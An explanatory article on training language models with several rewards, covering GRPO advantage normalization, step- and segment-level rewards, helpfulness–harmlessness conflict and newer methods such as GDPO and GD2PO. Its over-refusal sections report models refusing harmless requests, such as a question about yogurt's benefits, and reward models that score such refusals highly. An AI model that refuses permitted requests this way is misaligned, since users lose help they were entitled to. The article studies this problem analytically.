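# Step-level rewards and stability in reinforcement learning with conflicting objectives

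## How a language model is trained on several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of what it tries and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text and follow instructions. The score, or reward, may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, a second model trained to predict human preferences, or a language model acting as judge.

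Developers usually want more than one thing from the same model. A chat assistant should answer questions usefully but decline to help with crimes. A reasoning model should reach the right answer, keep its reasoning short and write in the user's language. These aims can conflict, and training on them together can fail in ways that training on one alone does not. Some researchers propose scoring the parts of a response separately, and claim that this makes training more stable. Whether they are right depends on how the scores are processed after a judge or program produces them.

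### From a sampled response to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. Typically the model receives a single reward at the end and none for the intermediate tokens.

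The rule for changing the parameters is the policy gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that token $a_t$ becomes more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than some baseline. The update makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $A_t$ determines how strong the change is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over sampled responses. The update doesn't require a formula for the reward, so a pass or fail result from a test suite is enough.

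The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the language model, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

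$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; the company's later reasoning model, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 16.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a group of four responses to a mathematics problem, with rewards of 1.0, 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.414. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. The update makes the response that scored 0.5 less likely, even though its reward was positive, because the other responses did better on average. If all four had scored 1.0, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

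Conventions for normalizing advantages vary slightly. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, divide by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, as the textbook does. The worked examples of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, divide by $G-1$, so two responses with rewards 0 and 1 have advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 instead of −1 and 1. For a fixed group size, this only rescales the advantages. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation at all, as Pavlenko and colleagues do in their experiments.

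Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which matters when objectives conflict. If a response contains good reasoning and a clumsy closing sentence, training makes both more likely or both less likely. GRPO also clips each update, so once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a set limit in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

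Most recipes also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, in order to limit garbled language, over-optimization of an imperfect reward and the loss of earlier skills. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps; Pavlenko and colleagues set it to zero. With several objectives, movement towards one leaves less room for movement that another might need. Programs can only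 estimate the divergence from samples, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of putting an estimate into the training objective. Training was stable with two of them, unstable with one and collapsed with the other. The only task reward in these experiments was for correct answers, so training can fail even when no objectives conflict.

### Which tokens a reward reaches

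Developers usually combine several rewards into one number before computing the advantage. This is called scalarization, and the number is most often a weighted sum $R = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, an early version of the model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. For the full model, the developers added a reward for the share of the reasoning written in the target language, which slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to read. They also added helpfulness and safety rewards for general prompts, with each prompt belonging to either the helpfulness set or the safety set.

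The helpfulness score was based only on the final summary, while the safety score was based on the whole response, including the reasoning. But GRPO applies a single advantage to every token in the response, so the helpfulness score also raises or lowers the probability of every token in the reasoning.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen Python process. The model writes one reasoning step about whether "kill" might refer to violence and a second identifying a process as a running program, then gives the right command. One scorer gives the reasoning 0.5 overall, a step-by-step scorer gives the two steps 0.2 and 0.8, and a third scorer gives the answer 0.9. The table shows the score each part of the response would receive under four schemes.

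| Scheme | First reasoning step | Second reasoning step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Summed outcome reward | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Step-level reward | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Segment-level reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An outcome reward is one score for a whole response, credited to all its tokens. A process reward is a score for part of a response, credited to that part. It is step-level if it covers a single reasoning step or, for a model that uses tools, a single action. It is segment-level if it covers a larger block, such as all the reasoning or the final answer. A process reward model is a learned model that scores intermediate steps. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which tokens deserve which score.

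GRPO can work with any of these. With segment-level rewards, it can compute one mean and standard deviation for the group's reasoning scores and another for its answer scores. Each response then has separate advantages for its reasoning and its answer. These can have opposite signs, so a single update can make the reasoning less likely and the answer more likely, which is impossible when the rewards are summed into one score.

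*DeepSeekMath* already included a step-level version of GRPO, though the table leaves out how it summed the scores. A process reward model scored the end of each step, the algorithm normalized those scores across the group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. In the example, the first reasoning step's advantage would include the scores for the second step and the answer. This makes sense when all the scores measure the same thing, because an early step affects the later ones. But if the reasoning and the answer have opposed objectives, the sum adds the answer's reward to the advantages of the reasoning tokens, which mixes the two objectives again despite the separate scores.

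The literature calls all of these schemes "dense" except the plain outcome reward, which causes a lot of confusion. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use "dense outcome-based" for the summed outcome reward, where two scores are added and every token receives the total. They use "dense process rewards" for a scheme that credits each objective only to its own segment. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses density to mean how often feedback arrives, so a process reward model makes the reward denser by scoring each step, and segment-level rewards fall in between. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also calls a process reward model's scores dense, but it applies the word to a single score that gives partial credit instead of a strict 0 or 1 as well.

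This last scheme uses only two scores per response, so its rewards are not dense in the ordinary sense. The summed version adds the same two scores together, and this scheme differs only in where it applies them. That difference alone may stabilize training, as Kim and Kumar found when they trained a model against over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. So "step-level rewards stabilize training" can mean either that more frequent feedback helps or that keeping objectives separate helps. A study of step-by-step scoring in mathematics, where the only objective is a correct answer, provides evidence about frequency but little evidence about separation.

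### Conflict and the Pareto front

Each objective has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves it fastest. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute conflict to gradients that oppose each other, in which case there may be no update that improves every objective.

Rewards can conflict to different degrees. Suppose a model has just two parameters, and the gradient of helpfulness is (1, 0) and that of harmlessness is (−0.5, 1). These partly conflict, since a step along the first lowers harmlessness. Their plain sum, (0.5, 1), still improves both. But if helpfulness is weighted at 0.9 and harmlessness at 0.1, the combined step is (0.85, 0.1), which improves helpfulness and makes harmlessness worse. A step that improves both exists unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one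 of them is zero. Chen and colleagues call a point where no such step exists Pareto critical.

Researchers compare finished models by dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the set of such models is the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model Mistral-7B scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on one dataset before further training. One version of the paper's method raised these scores to 7.48 and 7.92, and another raised them to 7.67 and 6.81. Both versions dominate the starting model and neither dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much one values each objective. An undominated model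 can still do badly on one objective. In the same comparison, a model trained on helpfulness alone was undominated because it was the most helpful, but its harmlessness was by far the worst.

### What instability looks like

Instability concerns the path that training takes, which makes it different from a trade-off. A run may settle smoothly on a rather cautious model, and a developer may dislike that result, but the training has worked. Four signs of instability are measurable.

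Training on conflicting rewards can make a model oscillate between behaviors. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the training of a model that handles images and text and can ask clarifying questions before it answers. Its reward included a term for safe answers and a penalty for refusing harmless inputs. In early experiments, when the two weights were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The developers fixed this by weighting safety far more heavily. Detecting such swings requires testing many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, because the final checkpoint's score only reflects the model's behavior when training ended.

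Another sign of a training failure is that one objective's score rises while another's falls. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. Under GRPO with a summed reward, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps. This looks like a training failure rather than an ordinary trade-off, though the two can look the same on a graph, because correctness kept rising throughout training when the same rewards were combined in a different way.

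The third problem is loss of output diversity. The standard measure is entropy, $-\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$ over the tokens $v$ that could come next, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. Developers often add an entropy bonus to the objective, but Yang and colleagues note that too small a bonus fails to prevent a collapse and too large a one makes the output excessively random. Some fall in entropy is harmless, since a model that has learned to solve a problem should give its answer a higher probability. Under GRPO, however, the loss of diversity can become permanent. Once all the responses to a prompt are alike, they receive the same score, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer push the model toward different responses.

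Finally, repeated runs of the same recipe can differ widely, depending on what is measured. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, but an average response length of 9,256 with a standard deviation of 1,076, about 12% of the mean. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the recipe very steady. Averages can also mislead because the variation need not be symmetrical. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. Two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, a larger gap than any change to the data or recipe produced in the study. This is one case, and not specifically a test of reinforcement learning, but someone comparing two reward schemes with one run of each could easily mistake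 such a gap for an effect of the rewards.

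## How far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

The standard example of conflicting objectives is HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which of two chatbot responses is better, published in 2022 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. One part concerns helpfulness and the other harmlessness, so training on both can push a model toward conflicting behavior. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, counted more than 28,000 monthly downloads of the dataset as of October 2026, and more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

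In each comparison in the dataset, people chose between two responses based on either helpfulness or harm, not both. The dataset therefore doesn't directly show how often people would rank the same two responses in opposite orders on the two criteria. Researchers have mostly measured conflict at later stages, in reward models, training runs and finished chatbots.

### Over-refusal

In finished chatbots, the trade-off now shows up mainly as over-refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse more toxic prompts also makes it refuse more prompts that only look toxic. For instance, a question about killing a Python process can look toxic because it contains the phrase "how to kill a python".

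To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model harmless but alarming prompts and have a second language model judge the responses, but the judges' instructions differ. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), the judge decides only whether the model refused without good reason. Kim and Kumar also use a five-point severity scale, on which 2 is a hedged or partial answer, 3 is a plain refusal, and 5 is a response that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. Two models with the same refusal rate could have very different severity scores.

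The largest of these measurements is an audit of 21 open-weight models by Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They recorded how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
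|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and answering toxic ones was −0.032, which is effectively zero. If greater safety always meant less helpfulness, the correlation would be clearly negative. Llama and Airavata refused more harmless prompts than Qwen but were no safer.

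The trade-off could still be real. Models differ in their training data and general quality, and those differences could hide a steep trade-off within each model as its developers push it towards safety. The second column of figures is less certain than the first, because the audit's two judge models agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance. The models are also at least a generation old, so the rates are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. Still, given the table, it is hard to argue that a safe model has to refuse one harmless question in ten.

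### Disagreement between reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives each response a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. With one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, developers can easily check how often the two models rank a pair of responses the same way.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) ran this check on responses from a model not yet optimized for either objective. If the two scores were unrelated, the reward models would agree on 50% of pairs.

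| Task | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Harmless, helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| Dialogue (BeaverTails) | Harmless, helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| Dialogue (BeaverTails) | Humorous, helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Humorous, helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Good summary, faithful | 43.6% | −0.191 |

On dialogue, the helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked roughly three in four pairs in opposite orders, so raising one score will usually lower the other. On summarization, the two scores were close to independent, so there was little trade-off for any training method to manage.

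However, some of the disagreement on dialogue comes from a flawed reward model. After training with a heavy weight on harmlessness, models refused questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness model that Lee and colleagues kept out of training penalized them. They consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing is correct. But agreement was almost identical on the two datasets, so we can't tell from low agreement whether the goals conflict or the reward model scores refusals too highly.

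Tanwar and Atanasova found the same fault in reward models that they trained themselves. They trained three kinds of reward model from each of six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families: one on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmless part and one on both. They used three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models in total. One of their tests used XSTest, which matches unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar. The harmless-only models picked the right response 98.7% of the time when the assistant should refuse, but 5.8% of the time when it should answer. For the helpful-only models, the figures were 11.5% and 91.4%.

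The models trained on both parts scored 86.1% and 63.9% on the two halves. The paper treats shortfalls like these as interference between the objectives, since the mixed models did worse on each half than the specialist for that half. That seems a little harsh, because a model that always favours refusal gets the first half right without learning anything about danger. Averaged over the two halves, the mixed models scored 75% and the specialists about 52%. The loss is clearer on a set of dangerous requests that an assistant should refuse, where the mixed models scored 41.6% and the harmless-only models 95.8%.

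### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the conflict inside the reward models. Each neuron in a model computes a number, its activation, for each input. They averaged every neuron's activation over the helpfulness data in the helpful-only model and over the harmlessness data in the harmless-only model, and kept the top 10% in each. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%.

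The researchers set these neurons' activations to zero to find out what they do. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmless-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpful-only model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. In the mixed model, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, whereas removing the neurons specific to either objective reduced it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is only about twice as large as each of the others, so its size alone doesn't explain the difference.

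The shared neurons may just do something basic that both objectives need. To test this, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each task +1 if the two specialists' activations changed performance in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, which supports the idea that the objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the evidence is weak, with an average of −0.039 compared with +0.088 for random neurons. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may have enough capacity to keep the objectives separate.

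### When one objective falls during training

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied the model being trained instead of the reward model. They define cross-objective interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another keeps improving. They tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, five using rewards and four using gradients, plus a method of their own. In all, they trained nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

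The main experiment used mathematics problems and three rewards, each 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required the right final answer, the clarity reward required a marked answer and visible steps, and the conciseness reward required a response shorter than the running average of all responses so far in training. As responses get shorter, that average falls, and the model has to write even less to earn the conciseness reward.

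The researchers also trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on each reward alone:

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.141 from its peak when the model trained on all three rewards and by 0.059 when it trained on accuracy alone, so general instability accounts for less than half of the larger drop. The table also suggests that the rest came from rewarding conciseness rather than clarity. Training on accuracy alone produced clear responses anyway, but a small model can't do much mathematics in 113 tokens.

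Interference depended heavily on the model. It appeared in 19 of 30 runs on these problems, and 18 of those were on two versions of Qwen2.5. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused it. The pattern was similar with GRPO, where 21 of 30 runs were affected. Among larger models, accuracy fell on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B, even as the latter's responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650.

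None of this is direct evidence about harmlessness. The study included a safety dataset and found no interference there, but its harmlessness score came from a toxic-language classifier and was already 0.999 before training.

Lu and Jiang explain the falls with covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Let $s$ be the combined score and $r_m$ the reward for objective $m$. They consider an update that raises the expected score while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. The best such update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For small $\eta$, the average reward on objective $m$ then changes by

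$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j \lambda_j \, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where the second equation applies when $s$ is a weighted sum with weights $\lambda_j$. An objective improves if the responses that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

Suppose a tenth of a model's responses are correct, half are short, and no short response is correct. The variance of accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its covariance with conciseness is −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 1.5 on conciseness, the weighted sum is 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015, so accuracy rises. Later, seven in ten responses are short, while a tenth of all responses are still correct. The covariance is now −0.07, and with the same weights the sum is 0.09 − 0.105 = −0.015, so accuracy falls.

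The formula fits some of the results. On an instruction-following test, the helpfulness reward, which was really a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower than it started. But the formula doesn't account for the paper's most striking result, which is that accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance was almost never negative. The formula describes one small, idealized step.

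Conflicting gradients don't account for it either. Two objectives conflict, by the usual definition, when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. Lu and Jiang measured these cosines during training on three models and found that they were mostly positive or zero and drifted towards zero, so gradient projection, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another, would have had little to remove.

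An objective can still fall in this situation, because the cosine only describes an infinitely small step. For a step of size $\eta$ in direction $d$, the paper proves that

$$r_m(\theta + \eta d) - r_m(\theta) \;\ge\; \eta \, \nabla r_m \cdot d \;-\; \frac{L_m}{2}\, \eta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2$$

where $L_m$ limits how quickly the gradient of objective $m$ can change. The first term is the gain from moving in a direction that suits the objective. The second is the most it can lose because the gradient changes along the way. If easy objectives make up most of $d$ and their gradients are nearly perpendicular to that of accuracy, the first term is small and the second is not. Accuracy may then fall even though no two gradients oppose each other. Noise from sampling can have the same effect on an objective that is barely improving. This shows that such a fall is possible, but not that it is what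 happened to Qwen2.5.

The paper also theorizes that models differ because training is more likely to stall when a model initially gives the best response a low probability. This theory is largely untested because some of the quantities in it require too much computation for modern models.

### What a change in reward placement could relieve

Some requests can't be met both helpfully and harmlessly. If a user asks how to make a bomb, the answer that satisfies the request is the harmful one. The same sentences raise the helpfulness score and lower the harmlessness score, so scoring parts of the response separately doesn't remove the conflict. The developer has to decide which goal takes priority.

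For other requests, helpfulness and harmlessness only appear to conflict. Lee and colleagues trained a model to follow weights stated in the prompt and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. With equal weights on the two objectives, it listed some animals and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence, which is both helpful and harmless.

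Applying a reward only to the final answer, rather than to each step, doesn't correct a bad score. A reward model that gives high scores for refusing to discuss yogurt is wrong in either case. Changing where the reward applies also can't separate objectives that the model has already combined into a single number. Developers first need a separate score for each objective, as the Safe RLHF method provides with its separate reward and cost models.

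Step-level rewards are most likely to help when the objectives concern different parts of a response. For example, a model may need to reason about whether a request is dangerous and then give a direct answer. If a reward for directness also applies to the reasoning, it can discourage the model from working out whether a user wants to kill a Python process or a snake. For accuracy and conciseness, the benefit depends on why the developer wants short responses. If readers want a short final answer, the conciseness reward can apply only to that answer, and the reasoning can be as long as necessary. If the developer wants to save computing power, the reasoning must also be shorter, so the two objectives conflict over the same tokens wherever the rewards are applied.

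Even in the favourable cases, the separation is incomplete because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. An update meant for one also changes the other.

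## Adding the rewards into one score

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. For helpfulness and safety, the score of a response is

$$R = w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{safe}}$$

where the developer picks $w$ between 0 and 1. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the result. But some good outcomes never get the highest score, and GRPO can badly distort the score when it turns it into an advantage.

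### Outcomes that no weight selects

Suppose a user asks a borderline question, and the model can refuse, comply in full, or compromise by answering part of it. The table gives made-up scores for each response and the weighted sum of those scores at three weights.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum at $w=0.3$ | Sum at $w=0.5$ | Sum at $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.730 | 0.550 | 0.370 |
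| Comply | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.440 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.515 |

The compromise doesn't have the highest score at any weight, because refusing scores higher whenever $w$ is below about 0.53 and complying scores higher whenever $w$ is above about 0.41. Yet neither dominates it, since refusing is less helpful and complying is less safe. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, the compromise lies below the straight line between the other two, where the Pareto front bends inward. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue from this geometry that fixed weights necessarily miss such parts of the front.

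That claim is too strong for a system that chooses at random, as language models do. A model that refuses half the time and complies half the time averages 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, which is better than the compromise on both. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies may be random, weighted sums can find every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once. The paper's example of weighted sums failing involves deterministic choices.

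The theorem is about averages, though, and few developers would want a chatbot that chooses randomly between refusing and complying. The weighted sum also doesn't determine how often the chatbot does each, because at the weight where the two tie, about 0.47, every mixture of them has the same score. A developer who wants the compromise every time needs a different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, which gives 0.1 for refusing, 0.2 for complying and 0.5 for the compromise.

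### Small differences and full-size updates

Now suppose that one reward scores the reasoning and another scores the answer, and that the model gives four responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.73 |

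The two rewards rank the responses in opposite orders and almost cancel in the sum. The standard deviation of the sums is only 0.022, so dividing by it turns a difference of 0.05 into an advantage of 1.73. The update makes every token of the fourth response more likely, including the worst reasoning in the group. It makes the other three responses equally less likely, although they differ a good deal.

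The size of the difference doesn't affect the advantages. If the fourth answer had scored 0.9005, they would have been the same, and if it had scored 0.85, all four would have changed sign. Noise in a judge model's scores could easily be that large, and it would then determine the direction of a full-size update.

Liu and colleagues describe a related loss of information. Suppose two responses are each scored with two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the responses' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response satisfies both objectives in the second case.

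Removing the division by the standard deviation separates the two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 in the first and ±1 in the second. But it failed badly when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time on average, while GRPO without the division produced it 0% of the time. This may be because one point for format is small next to a six-point range for correctness, and without the division, differences in format aren't scaled up in groups where all the responses are equally correct.

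### Normalizing each reward separately

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each reward before adding:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad S^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

Here $r_k^{(j)}$ is reward $k$ for response $j$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the responses to one prompt. GDPO then normalizes $S$ by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole batch of prompts, so that updates don't grow as developers add more rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge. The order of normalizing and weighting also matters for Lagrange multipliers, the weights that constrained training adjusts automatically.

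GDPO distinguishes the two cases above, giving advantages of ±0.7071 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1.4142 for totals of 0 and 2. On tool calling, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. On mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on the AIME competition problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training with either method, so GDPO shortened its responses with little change in accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five benchmarks.

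This is what separate normalization does to the four responses:

| Response | Reasoning advantage | Answer advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | −1.26 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.48 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| 4 | −1.34 | 1.45 | 0.11 |

This is an improvement, because the fourth response no longer gets an advantage of 1.73 for a difference of 0.05. But the separate advantages mostly cancel, leaving sums about 95% smaller in absolute size. The effect of batch normalization then depends on the other prompts. If the rewards mostly agree on those prompts, these sums stay tiny. If every prompt looked like this one, the batch's standard deviation would be about 0.11, and dividing by it would stretch the sums back to between −1.48 and 1.02.

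When rewards are 0 or 1, they can cancel completely. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are all 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. GDPO's advantages also sum to zero for each response, because it adds 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 from one reward to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 from the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but that is true only before they are added. Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't prevent this when they rank the responses in opposite orders. A method that credits each reward only to its own segment of the response would keep both sets of advantages.

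Weights also give only rough control over priorities. In the mathematics experiments, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and models earned it first regardless of the weights. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

Redefining the length reward so that only correct responses could earn it worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its original 55.4%. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. The accuracy gain of 4.6 points is larger than the 2.9 points from replacing GRPO with GDPO. Short wrong answers no longer earned any reward, so the two rewards conflicted less often.

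### Dropping responses whose rewards disagree

In June 2026 another team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, addressed the cancellation directly. Their method normalizes each reward separately and then ignores the responses on which the rewards disagree. The strict version drops any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. The softer version computes how much of the signal survives the addition,

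$$\text{SNR}_j = \frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k^{(j)}\right|}$$

and drops responses below a threshold, such as 0.8. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Both versions then multiply the update for each prompt by the fraction of its responses that remain, so a prompt with mostly conflicting responses has little influence.

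The researchers trained two models for helpfulness and safety on prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. These are the average scores from the two reward models over three test sets:

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO, strict | GD2PO, softer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 | 5.667 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 | 5.779 |

The differences are small, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs. The paper reports that spread for tool calling with two rewards. There, the strict version's accuracy was 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than the best alternative's, and its standard deviations over five runs were 1.6 to 5 points.

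*GD2PO* also tests the premise that conflicting responses harm training. The researchers ranked each prompt's responses by the ratio above and trained Qwen2.5-3B on only one half of them. Accuracy was 61.8% with the more consistent half, 60.7% with the more conflicted half and 61.6% with all the responses. The order is as predicted, but the differences are small, so the conflicting responses can't be harming training much. *GPDPO* (2026), which instead uses comparisons between responses on which the rewards agree, reports one run in which GD2PO's correctness reward late in training averaged 1.40, slightly below GRPO's 1.42, while GPDPO's reached 1.63.

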